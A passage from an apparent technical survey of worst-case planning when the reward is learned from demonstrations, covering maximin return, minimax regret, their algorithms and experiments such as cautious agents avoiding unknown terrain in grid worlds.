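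The criterion can distinguish between policies again when the task has an end. If the process stops at a goal and the reward is −1 per step, a policy's return is minus the number of steps it takes, so shorter paths earn more. Demonstrations can also rule out this reward, because an optimal expert who takes a detour to stay on grass can't be minimising the number of steps. Huang and colleagues use such a setting in their grid experiments, where the agent has to reach a goal cell and each cell's reward depends on its terrain.

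Shared features help in a different way, by letting the learner apply evidence from earlier demonstrations to the new environment. If an expert avoided mud in one grid, the learner can infer something about mud in any other. Features alone don't remove the problem of the constant reward, because when each cell has exactly one type of terrain, a weight of −1 on every type makes the reward −1 everywhere. This reward distinguishes between policies only because there is a goal cell.

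Suppose the learner is choosing the driver's route home and scores each route by its time and tolls. It counts each minute as −1, and her choices on toll-free roads have confirmed that she wants to save time. It has no evidence about tolls but assumes that a dollar is as bad as something between zero and one extra minute. One road takes 20 minutes and costs $5, so its return is between −25 and −20. Another takes 23 minutes and is free, so its return is −23. Under maximin return, the learner takes the free road because the toll road's return could be as low as −25. Under minimax regret, it takes the toll road with probability 0.6, because the toll road could be worse than the free road by at most 2, while the free road could be worse than the toll road by as much as 3. If the toll were $2, the toll road's return would be at least −22, and the learner would choose it under both criteria.

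### The swapped exits

Maximin return gives no advice at all about the swapped exits, because the constant reward of −1 holds every policy's guarantee at −10.

Minimax regret does distinguish between the actions. Action 1 may be up to 20 worse than action 2 or up to 4 better. If the planner takes action 1 with probability q, its regret is 20q at the first extreme and 4(1 − q) at the second.

| Probability of action 1 | Lowest return | Regret if action 1 is worse by 20 | Regret if action 1 is better by 4 | Largest regret |
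|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/6 | −10 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |

The planner can't do better than the last row, because raising the probability increases the first regret and lowering it increases the second. Always taking action 1, as the expert does, has the largest regret of any policy.

The 10/3 is an average over the planner's random choice of action. With probability 1/6 the planner takes action 1 and may lose 20. Over many runs, the average loss per run settles at no more than about 10/3. If the planner acts only once and a loss of 20 would be disastrous, choosing action 2 with certainty is more cautious, since it never loses more than 4. The formal criterion allows randomisation, so anyone who wants this stricter guarantee has to restrict the planner to deterministic policies.

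### Regret needs limits on the rewards

Minimax regret avoids the problem of the constant reward, because every policy has zero regret under that reward. But it fails when rewards are unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli's paper on reward centroids gives an example of this in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

The agent begins in a start state with three actions, and the expert takes action 1. In the old environment, every action takes the agent out of the start state for good, and action 1 leads to an absorbing state s₁. In the new environment, action 1 keeps the agent in the start state, while the other two actions lead to absorbing states other than s₁. Let k be any positive number and let γ be 0.9 in both environments. Two rewards are enough to defeat every policy:

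- The first gives 0 in the start state and k at every step elsewhere. In the old environment every policy leaves at once and earns 9k, so the expert is optimal. In the new environment, a policy that always takes action 1 stays in the start state and earns 0, whereas leaving earns 9k. Its regret is 9k.
- The second gives k for action 1 in the start state, k at every step in s₁, and 0 otherwise. In the old environment the expert earns 10k, the highest possible return. In the new environment, repeating action 1 also earns 10k, but a policy that leaves the start state earns nothing afterwards. Leaving at once has a regret of 10k. Tossing a coin at each step between staying and leaving earns about 0.9k, so its regret is about 9.1k.

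Every policy loses an amount proportional to k under at least one of these rewards. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the criterion can't rank them.

The same thing happens in almost every transfer problem with an optimal expert. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive constant k leaves it feasible and multiplies all regrets by k. Without limits on the size of rewards, a policy's worst-case regret is therefore zero if the policy is optimal under every feasible reward and infinite otherwise. Maximum regret is then useful only when the demonstrations already determine what to do.

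The planner therefore needs a bounding set, and its choice can determine the policy. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias the usual limits of −1 and 1 introduce compared with some other bounded set. In the swapped two-exit example we can calculate the effect. Keep x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, but vary the limits on l and r, the rewards per step in the two exits:

| Limits on l and r | Action 1 minus action 2 | Probability of action 1 | Largest regret |
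|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −20 to 4 | 1/6 | 10/3 |
| −1/3 to 1/3 | −8 to 4 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| −1/9 to 1/9 | −4 to 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0 only | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

The demonstrations are the same in every row. With the usual limits, the planner mostly avoids the expert's action because an exit counts nine times as much as a single step. With limits of ±1/9, the exits have the same total influence as the first action, so the planner chooses between the two actions with equal probability. If the exits have no value, the expert must have taken action 1 for its own reward or been indifferent, so the planner copies the expert.

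The answer depends on the convention. For example, we could scale each reward so that the best and worst policies in the new environment differ by exactly 1, leaving out rewards under which all policies are equal. The two kinds of mistake would then be equally bad, however large the original losses were, and the planner would again toss a coin.

Setting the same limits on every entry is an assumption about how much each part of the task can matter, even if it looks neutral. It is better to base the limits on knowledge of the task. In the driving example, the assumption that a dollar is worth at most one minute came from a view about drivers, and a different view would change the route. Shifting all the limits by the same amount does not affect minimax regret. For instance, replacing rewards between −1 and 1 with rewards between −0.5 and 1.5 adds the same amount to every policy's return.

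### Measuring how informative the data are

Minimax regret produces a policy and a number, which is 6.7 in the two-route case and 10/3 with the swapped exits. If the true reward is in R, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. In the robustness paper, Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It is zero when a single policy is optimal under every reward in R, and large when the data leave open a question that matters for the task.

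Their definition covers more tasks than planning. A task consists of a set of possible answers x and a loss L(r,x), the cost of giving answer x when the true reward is r. The uninformativeness is

min over x of max over r in R of L(r,x).

For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. If the task is instead to estimate how much better one policy is than another, x is a number and the loss is the absolute error. If the true difference could lie anywhere between m and M, the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, which is then (M − m)/2.

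The same data can be much more informative for one task than for another. In the expert's own environment, demonstrations from an optimal expert have an uninformativeness of zero for planning, since copying the expert is always optimal. After the exits swap, the uninformativeness for planning rises to 10/3. For estimating action 1's advantage over action 2, it is 12, because the advantage ranges from −20 to 4 and even the best estimate, −8, can be off by 12. The planner can do fairly well without knowing the advantage precisely, because choosing action 2 loses at most 4.

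Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the estimation task with a simulated agent that values three kinds of object on a three-lane road. They estimate how much the agent prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, the preference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, was therefore guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true value, which was 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

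This measure replaces an earlier yes-or-no test by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, which treated the data as ambiguous for a task unless all feasible rewards led to the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test ignores the size of the disagreement. Their example is a one-step problem with three actions and two feasible rewards. The first reward assigns the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second assigns them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The two rewards have different optimal actions, so the data fail the test. But if Δ is 0.1, choosing action 1 loses at most 0.1 under either reward.

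An equal mixture of the first two actions loses 0.5 under the first reward, so Lazzati and Metelli's suggestion that it would be better still is a slip. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ), about 91% of the time, and action 2 otherwise. Its maximum regret is Δ/(1 + Δ), about 0.09, so randomising hardly improves on action 1. The example still supports their objection to the test.

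Another of their examples shows that a cautious choice can differ from the best choice under any candidate reward. One reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A planner that must pick one action can lose up to 1 with either of the first two, but loses only 0.5 with the third. The third action isn't optimal under either reward, and no average of the two makes it strictly better than both of the others. Selecting a feasible reward first and then planning for it would therefore give no basis for choosing the third action over the other two.

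If the uninformativeness is higher than the user can accept, better planning won't reduce it. The user can collect more data, which removes rewards from R and so can't increase any policy's largest regret. Otherwise, the user can accept a weaker kind of guarantee or make a stronger assumption about the expert. In the two-route case, assuming that the expert is within 5 of optimal, instead of within 25, halves the uninformativeness from 6.7 to 3.3. Lazzati and Metelli warn that a stronger assumption reduces only the error the learner can calculate. If the top route is actually worse by 20, the true reward is no longer in R. The planner now takes that route two thirds of the time and loses 13.3 on average, four times the worst loss it had calculated.

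## Computing a worst-case policy

Under both worst-case criteria, an adversary picks the reward, but maximin return is much easier to compute than minimax regret. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so under maximin return the adversary minimises a linear function. Under minimax regret, the adversary maximises the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return, and the best achievable return also changes with the reward.

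In a small environment with known dynamics, maximin return can be computed by linear programming. Linear constraints on V and c define the feasible set, and the limits on rewards add a few more, so finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is a linear program. This minimisation has a *dual*, a linear program that maximises and has the same optimal value. Replacing the minimisation with its dual leaves a single maximisation over the policy's occupancy measure and the dual variables. With 100 states, 5 actions and an expert that takes one action in each state, this program has about 1,500 variables, which standard solvers handle easily.

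The program grows with the number of states, so it becomes impractical in large environments. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state. Each feature is between 0 and 1 and each weight is between −1 and 1. Let μ be the vector of a policy's discounted feature totals and w the vector of weights. The policy's return is w·μ, and the problem is to

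maximise z, subject to z ≤ w·μ for every feasible w,

where μ must be the feature vector of some policy. This program has only k + 1 unknowns. But it has infinitely many constraints, and nobody has a list of the vectors μ that policies can achieve.

### An exact method built on an ordinary planner

Huang and colleagues deal with both difficulties using *separation oracles*. A separation oracle takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to a given set or returns a linear inequality that every member of the set satisfies and the point violates. They build the three oracles they need from an ordinary planner, meaning any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for a known reward.

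- **Is w feasible?** The planner finds the best policy for w in the expert's environment. If this policy beats the expert by more than the expert's assumed maximum loss ε, then w is not feasible, and the comparison between the two policies supplies the inequality.
- **Can any policy achieve μ?** The oracle looks for weights under which μ would score higher than the planner's best policy in the new environment. If it finds some, no policy can achieve μ.
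- **Do μ and z satisfy the program?** After checking that μ is achievable, the oracle finds the feasible weights w that give μ the lowest return. If z is higher than that return, the inequality is z ≤ w·μ.

In the two-route case, we can treat the two candidate rewards as features, so the top route has totals (100, 70) and the bottom route has (90, 90). Suppose the expert, who takes the top route, is within 10 of optimal. The weights (0, 1) are not feasible, because under them the bottom route is better by 20. The first oracle returns the inequality 10w₁ − 20w₂ + 10 ≥ 0, where w₁ and w₂ are now the two weights. It also rules out many other weights, such as (0.1, 0.9). For the second oracle, no policy achieves the totals (100, 90), because they would score 190 under weights (1, 1) and the better route scores only 180.

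The *ellipsoid method* uses these answers to find a solution. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain the solution, and submits its centre to the oracle. If the centre violates a constraint, the inequality shows which half of the ellipsoid to discard. If the centre is acceptable, the method discards the half with lower z. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the problem's description.

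The result is a feature vector, which must still be converted into a policy. The oracle called the planner many times while confirming that this vector is achievable, and some mixture of the resulting policies has exactly these feature totals. Another linear program finds the mixing probabilities.

Huang and colleagues prove that the whole procedure runs in polynomial time if the planner does, but they expect it to be slow in practice. The main program runs the ellipsoid method, and the second oracle runs it again to answer each query.

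### Follow the perturbed leader

Their practical algorithm plays the game repeatedly instead. It starts with an arbitrary policy and arbitrary weights, then repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Add up the weights from all earlier rounds, add a random number to each entry, and use the planner to find the best policy for the result.
2. Add up the feature vectors of the policies from all earlier rounds, add a random number to each entry, and find the feasible weights that give this total the lowest return.

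The random numbers lie between 0 and k√T. Without them, a tiny change in the totals could reverse a player's choice from one round to the next, and an opponent who anticipated each reversal could win every round. The method is called *follow the perturbed leader* because each player makes the choice that would have done best so far after the totals are randomly perturbed.

The output is a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random, with equal probability, and follows it throughout. To see why the mixture is nearly optimal, suppose each player's total over the T rounds is within B of what its best single choice would have achieved in hindsight. Then

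lowest return of the mixture ≥ average return during play − B/T
≥ best return under the average weights − 2B/T
≥ maximin return − 2B/T.

The first step uses the adversary's bound and the second uses the planner's. The third works because the feasible set is convex, so the average of the adversary's weights is itself feasible. B grows in proportion to k²√T, so the error is of order k²/√T. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, it is at most

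k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T.

With five features, about 117,000 rounds are enough to get an error of at most 1 with 95% probability, and 100 times as many are enough for an error of at most 0.1. The constants in the proof assume that returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts them between −5 and 5 here. These counts are upper bounds, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

The guarantee applies only to the mixture, because a single round's policy may do worse under the worst-case reward. In the example with swapped exits and a noisy expert, tossing a coin guaranteed −9.5, while either action alone guaranteed only −10. A planner that optimises for one reward will normally return a single action, but over many rounds the two actions appear about equally often, so the mixture approaches the coin toss. If the dynamics are known, the user can replace the mixture with a single randomised policy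 that has the same average occupancy measure.

Several other algorithms solve such games by the same averaging argument, but many of them keep a separate weight for every deterministic policy. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ such policies. Follow the perturbed leader needs only the running totals and a planner, and Huang and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate approximate planner gives a similar guarantee. The first step of each round takes one call to the planner, but if the feasible set comes from a demonstration, the second step takes many, because every feasibility check requires planning in the expert's environment.

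### Why minimax regret is harder

After the exits swap, the value of action 1 minus that of action 2, which we call D, ranges from −20 to 4. If the planner tosses a coin, its regret is |D|/2, which is 0 at D = 0 and rises in both directions, to 2 at D = 4 and 10 at D = −20. If we search for the worst reward by starting at D = 1 and making small changes that increase the regret, we end up at D = 4 and wrongly conclude that the largest regret is 2 instead of 10.

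In any environment, a fixed policy's regret is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each alternative policy, so it is convex. Its maximum over a polytope of rewards is therefore at a corner, but many corners can be local maxima without being the global maximum. Checking every corner is impractical because, even with 10 states and 5 actions, the limits on the 50 reward entries alone produce 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵.

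Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists. Dynamic programming, which solves ordinary MDPs one stage at a time, does not avoid this difficulty. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* explains that working stage by stage would let the adversary choose a different reward at each stage, making the adversary too powerful.

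### Adding one bad reward at a time

The planner's side of the problem is easy. Given a short list of rewards, a linear program finds the policy whose largest regret over the list is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation* therefore uses *constraint generation*, which begins with a short list and extends it only when necessary:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the rewards on the list.
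2. Search the whole feasible set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the value from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and repeat.

With the swapped exits, suppose the list contains only the reward with D = 4. The planner takes action 1, which has no regret under that reward. The search then finds the reward with D = −20, under which action 1 has a regret of 20. With both rewards on the list, the planner takes action 1 with probability 1/6, which gives a regret of 10/3 under each reward. No feasible reward gives this policy a higher regret, so the algorithm stops after two rounds.

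Only step 2 is difficult. Regan and Boutilier solve it exactly with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1, depending on whether the adversary's policy takes a given action in a given state. In their tests on random environments, the algorithm needed few rounds, but the time per round rose so steeply with the number of states that the exact version was practical only for small problems. Computing maximin policies took much less time.

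They also tried two approximations to step 2. One alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and finding the reward that most favours that policy over the planner's policy. Each half is a linear program, but the procedure can get stuck in the way described above. Starting from D = 1, it selects action 1, moves to D = 4, selects action 1 again and stops.

The other approximation lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one. In random environments, its estimate of the minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. It took less than three seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a controller divides computing resources between two servers. The reward it finds is always feasible but may not be the worst one, so the reported regret can be too low and is not a guaranteed upper bound.

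### Listing every policy that could be best

Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper makes step 2 easier by listing policies instead of rewards. The list contains the *nondominated* policies, which are those that are optimal under at least one feasible reward. The adversary's alternative is always the best policy for the chosen reward, so it must be on this list. For each listed policy, a small linear program finds the feasible reward that gives it the largest advantage over the planner's policy. The largest of these advantages is the planner's maximum regret. With the swapped exits, the list contains only "take action 1" and "take action 2", so two linear programs are enough. Once the list was available, this method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version on random problems with 3 to 7 states.

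An algorithm called πWitness builds the list. It starts with one nondominated policy and tries changing its action in a single state. If some feasible reward makes the changed policy better than every policy on the list, πWitness computes an optimal policy for that reward and adds it. It then does the same for each new policy. Regan and Boutilier prove that the list is complete once no such change helps.

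The running time is polynomial in the length of the list, so NP-hard cases must come from very long lists. In tests with 64 states, the length depended mostly on the number of free parameters in the reward:

| Free parameters in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

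The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies only from 3 to 11. Minimax regret is therefore far more manageable when a few features determine the reward than with a feasible set without features, where an optimal expert leaves S×A free dimensions, or 320 for 64 states and 5 actions.

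A partial list of policies can also give good results. Let ε be the largest loss, under any feasible reward, from using the best policy on the partial list instead of the optimal one. The computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the resulting policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. In tests with 256 states and six free parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Generating them took under two hours, but each regret calculation afterwards took less than half a second.

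πWitness does not reveal how large ε is, so its user can't state a guarantee. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, fix this with another way of building the list. They divide the feasible set into regions according to which listed policy is best. The loss from using the partial list is convex within each region, so it is largest at a corner of some region. The algorithm calculates the loss at each corner, adds the optimal policy for the worst one, and stops when the largest loss is below a chosen limit. After 500 policies, the largest loss was under 1% of its initial value. The method was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its lead shrank as the number of reward parameters grew.

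The list can also shrink as the learner gathers evidence. New evidence removes rewards from the feasible set, and some policies are then no longer optimal under any remaining reward. A small linear program identifies these policies, and removing them makes room for others that improve the approximation.

### Rob-ReL: comparing two policies

No algorithm from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute a worst-case policy over a feasible reward set in large environments. The closest recent work is Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), from Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper. It uses demonstrations from near-optimal experts and comparisons between trajectories or policies to estimate how much better one given policy is than another, but it does not plan.

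This is an easier problem than minimax regret. With both policies fixed, the difference in their returns is linear in the reward, and each piece of evidence restricts the reward to a convex set. A search for the largest or smallest difference therefore can't get stuck at a misleading local optimum. Rob-ReL works as follows:

1. It uses recorded trajectories to estimate how often each policy visits each state and action. It also explores the environment of each demonstration to estimate its dynamics.
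2. It finds the smallest feasible difference m by changing the reward in small steps that lower the difference. Whenever the reward violates a constraint, it raises a penalty that pushes the reward back towards the feasible set.
3. It finds the largest feasible difference M in the same way.
4. It returns the midpoint (m + M)/2 as its answer and half the gap, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

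Data errors add at most ε to the guaranteed error, with probability at least 1 − δ, if Rob-ReL has about

(SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)) log(1/δ)

trajectories from each policy. Exploring each demonstration's environment takes a similar number, with log(1/δ) replaced by S + log(1/δ). Here ξ is a safety margin, and the proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with ξ to spare. With 100 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = ξ = 1, this comes to about 5 × 10⁹ trajectories from each policy and 1.6 × 10¹¹ for exploration, ignoring constants.

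The margin also restricts which experts the guarantee covers. If an expert is within t of optimal, ξ can't exceed t, because no reward makes the expert better than optimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an expert assumed to be exactly optimal (t = 0). Once t is the limiting factor, halving it at least quadruples the bound.

Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on the three-lane road described earlier. Each lane position can contain a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, which gives 12 states, and the agent drives for five steps. Rob-ReL received one demonstration and five comparisons as evidence. Its answer of 0.2 was 0.19 from the true difference, well within the guaranteed maximum error of 0.82. But the feasible range, −0.62 to 1.02, includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy the agent preferred.

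The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so it illustrates the optimisation but does not test the sample bound. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Rob-ReL covers only some reward-learning problems, and call for algorithms for the rest. Rob-ReL might be useful in planning, because Regan and Boutilier's method also requires the largest feasible difference between two policies. Rob-ReL could estimate these differences from data, but it would need recorded trajectories from every policy on the list.

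### A set of policies for a reward revealed later

So far the planner has had to commit to one policy without ever learning the reward. Sometimes it can instead prepare several policies and choose among them once someone specifies the reward. In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study this problem without demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and look for a set of policies whose best member does as well as possible under the worst weights.

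Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm starts with the optimal policy for a random reward. Each iteration finds the reward weights under which the best policy in the set has the lowest return, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the set. Finding the weights is a convex problem and therefore easy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case return strictly improves with each iteration until the algorithm stops, at which point no single additional policy would help. Adding two policies at once might still help, so the final set may not be the best one.

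One experiment, on a grid with several types of object, compared this method with planning for random rewards and with planning for one feature at a time. The results were averaged over 500 random test rewards, although the method optimises the worst case. It reached an average return of 0.1 with 4 policies, while the two alternatives needed 7 and 9. It also produced a variety of movements and postures in simulations of walking and hopping bodies.

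Constant rewards limit this method too. If exactly one feature is active at each step and returns are scaled by 1 − γ, every policy's feature totals add up to 1. A weight of −1/√d on every feature then gives every policy a return of −1/√d, so no set can guarantee a higher return. With five features, the limit is about −0.45, which the algorithm reached on the grid.

A learner with demonstrations could restrict the weights to a feasible set, which is also convex. The shape of the set matters, however, because if each weight can range from −1 to 1, the worst case is always −1 on every feature, whatever policies the planner has already prepared. The algorithm plans for that one reward and then stops, so it never builds a varied set of policies.

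## How cautious worst-case policies become

A worst-case policy is too cautious if it gives up a lot of return under the true reward to guard against rewards that turn out to be false. If nothing has changed since the demonstrations, this cost is zero. Suppose the new environment is identical to the old one, including the starting point, and the expert is exactly optimal. Then J(π,r) ≤ J(π_E,r) for every policy π and every feasible reward r, and the expert's policy solves both criteria:

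- **Minimax regret:** regret is never negative and the expert's is zero under every feasible reward, so no policy has a smaller maximum regret.
- **Maximin return:** under the reward that is worst for the expert, every other policy earns at most what the expert earns, so no policy has a higher guaranteed return.

Other policies may tie with the expert under maximin return. Under minimax regret, with rewards between −1 and 1, a policy can tie with an expert that takes one action per state only if it takes the same actions in the states the expert visits. The feasible set includes a reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions in those states and −1 for the alternatives, so any deviation has positive regret and worst-case planning amounts to imitation. In their robustness paper, Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation-learning algorithms already fit their worst-case approach.

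### Where the caution comes from

Worst-case policies become cautious when the dynamics have changed, when the agent meets states or features the expert never met, or when the expert may not have been optimal.

The two-exit example shows the effect of changed dynamics. Suppose each action leads to the wrong exit on some fraction of runs, and the planner uses minimax regret:

| Runs with the wrong exit | Action 1 minus action 2 | Probability of action 1 | Largest regret |
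|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.4 to 16.4 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| 50% | −2 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | −11 to 3 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| 100% | −20 to 4 | 0.17 | 3.3 |

After a small change, the planner still copies the expert almost every time. At 50%, both actions lead to the same mix of exits, so only the immediate rewards matter. The demonstrations don't show which of those is higher, so the planner chooses each action with equal probability. When the exits swap completely, it mostly avoids the expert's action. If the expert only wanted to take action 1 (x₁ = 1 and the rest zero), this policy loses 0.83 on average and copying the expert loses nothing. If the expert wanted to be in L (l = 1 and the rest zero), the policy loses 1.5 and copying loses 9.

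If the true reward is in the set, the return lost to this caution is at most the policy's maximum regret. Maximin return gives no such limit, because it does not measure how much better another policy might have done.

Unfamiliar features have a more direct effect. A feature that never occurs in the expert's environment, like the tolls in the driving example, can have any weight within the limits. Under maximin return, the adversary gives it the lowest permitted weight, so the agent plans as if the feature were as bad as the limits allow. Many ordinary offline reinforcement learning methods work similarly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that restricting updates to recorded actions amounts to assigning the minimum reward to every state-action pair missing from the data.

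Minimax regret also takes into account the reward lost by avoiding something good. Suppose a shortcut crosses one unknown cell, and a detour around it lowers the return by 0.2. If the cell's reward is between −1 and 1, the shortcut may be worse than the detour by up to 0.8 or better by up to 1.2. Under maximin return the planner takes the detour, but under minimax regret it takes the shortcut 60% of the time. If the cell's reward can't be positive, the shortcut is better by at most 0.2, and the planner takes it only 20% of the time under minimax regret. The planner therefore avoids the unknown completely because of maximin return and the lower limit on the reward, and other worst-case criteria need not have this effect.

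Doubt about the expert's skill can change the planner's choice even when the environment is unchanged. If the expert in the two-exit example may be as much as 1 below optimal, action 1 may be anywhere from 1 worse than action 2 to 20 better. Under minimax regret, the planner then takes action 1 about 95% of the time instead of always. After the exits swap, the same doubt raises the largest regret from 3.3 to 4.

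More recordings of the same expert can't remove this doubt, because they show what the expert does but not how far its behaviour is from optimal. Villin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a noisy expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. In that case, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, and no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error.

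### Unknown terrain and unknown blocks

In 2018, Huang and colleagues tested maximin return on grids where each cell's terrain determines its reward. The expert acted on a 10×10 grid divided equally among four types of terrain. Each step carried a penalty between 0 and 0.5, depending on the terrain, and reaching the goal earned 10. The planner then acted on a 50×50 grid in which a fifth type, red, covered a fifth of the cells. It assumed that the expert was within 0.5 of optimal and had no information about the red terrain.

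The baseline was an ordinary planner that knew the four familiar weights and drew the weight of red at random between −1 and 0. Over 100 runs with the same expert, the maximin policy never entered red, while the baseline sometimes crossed it. The maximin policy used the other terrains in roughly the same proportions as the expert. In a second version, each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, and the maximin policy kept further from red. It still occasionally slipped onto red, but much less often than the baseline did.

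The computation was manageable. The researchers ran follow-the-perturbed-leader for 5,000 rounds, far fewer than the theoretical bound suggests. In a separate timing test with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

The avoidance of red follows almost directly from the lower limit on weights. In the reported runs, the familiar terrains have costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 per step. A planner that assigns red a cost of 1 treats one red cell as equivalent to ten cells of the lowest-cost terrain. The baseline's random weight gives red an average cost of only 0.5, so it is unsurprising that the baseline entered red more often.

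The experiment does not show which policy was better. Red had no true weight, so the researchers could count each policy's visits to red but could not calculate its return. A policy that always avoids red does well on this measure even if red would have been the best terrain on the map. The researchers also used only maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every feasible reward. This excludes maps where avoiding low-reward terrain would keep the agent from the goal, which is where caution would do the most harm.

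Huang and colleagues' other experiment used cart-pole, a standard control task where a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The reward was 1 for every step the episode lasted. They added two blocks, stretches of track with an extra reward or penalty. The blue block ran from −1.2 to 0 and the yellow block from 0.6 to 1.8. Expert A had learned the task with only the blue block, which subtracted 2 per step, and expert B with only the yellow block, which added 2 per step. Both experts moved right.

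Both blocks were present, and the planner was not given the reward for either. With only expert A's policy, it kept the cart in a narrow range slightly to the right of the centre to avoid both blocks. When it also had expert B's policy, it let the cart move further right, onto the yellow block. An expert that chooses to spend time on the yellow block is unlikely to find it harmful, so the second policy ruled out the rewards that had kept the cart away.

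Huang and colleagues reported where the cart spent its time but not its return, though their settings allow a rough estimate of the reward it lost by avoiding the yellow block. Expert B averaged more than 1,000 per episode, whereas a cart that stayed between the blocks for 500 steps would earn 500. With expert A's policy alone, the cautious cart therefore lost about half of the available return.

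### How modelling choices change the caution

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward function written by a designer instead of demonstrations. The designer checked this proxy reward only in a training environment, so the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that

P(proxy | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the vector of feature totals that the proxy's behaviour produces in training, and β measures confidence in the designer. One of the paper's approximations treats the proxy as if it were β demonstrations of that behaviour, which makes the problem very similar to IRL. The robot samples rewards that fit the evidence, then chooses the trajectory that does best under the worst of them.

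The experiments take place in Lavaland, a grid where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot to consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot touched lava and compared it with a robot that took the proxy literally. They tested four versions:

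- Lava has its own label, but the designer never considered what weight it should have.
- Two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but in the test one mistakes lava for the target and the other mistakes it for grass.
- The robot observes 50 numbers for each cell instead of a label, and the designer fits a reward directly to these numbers.
- The robot observes the same numbers, but the designer first trains a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target.

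The cautious robot largely avoided lava in the first three versions. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which has no category for lava and sometimes labels it as the target. As in the terrain experiment, the measure can't detect excessive caution, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good things it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer about them.

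How cautious a worst-case policy is depends on whether the adversary picks one reward for the whole trajectory or a new one at each step. Suppose one sampled reward gives −1 for mud and 1 for sand, and another gives the reverse. A path crosses one cell of each, while a familiar road earns −1 in total. If the adversary picks one reward for the whole trajectory, the path earns 0 in the worst case, so the robot takes it. If the adversary picks a new reward at each step, the path earns −2 and the robot takes the road, even though no single reward in the sample makes both terrains bad.

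In a preliminary comparison, choosing a new worst reward at each step was substantially better at avoiding lava than choosing one for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because they used a limited sample of rewards. If each unknown terrain is penalised by a tenth of the samples, independently of the others, only one sample in 1,000 penalises three given terrains at once. Without such a sample, no single reward can penalise all three, but choosing a reward at each step can use a different sample for each terrain. A planner with an exact description of the feasible set doesn't have this sampling problem, so changing the reward at each step mainly guards it against combinations of penalties that no feasible reward contains.

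The encoding of the features can also change the decision, because maximin return depends on the overall level of returns under each reward. Suppose a designer shifts the features so that one of two actions has the value zero on all of them. That action then earns 0 under every reward, so the planner chooses it unless the other action is better under every sampled reward. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the planner needs to compare returns with some reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

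- **The initial state.** Its reward is set to zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree.
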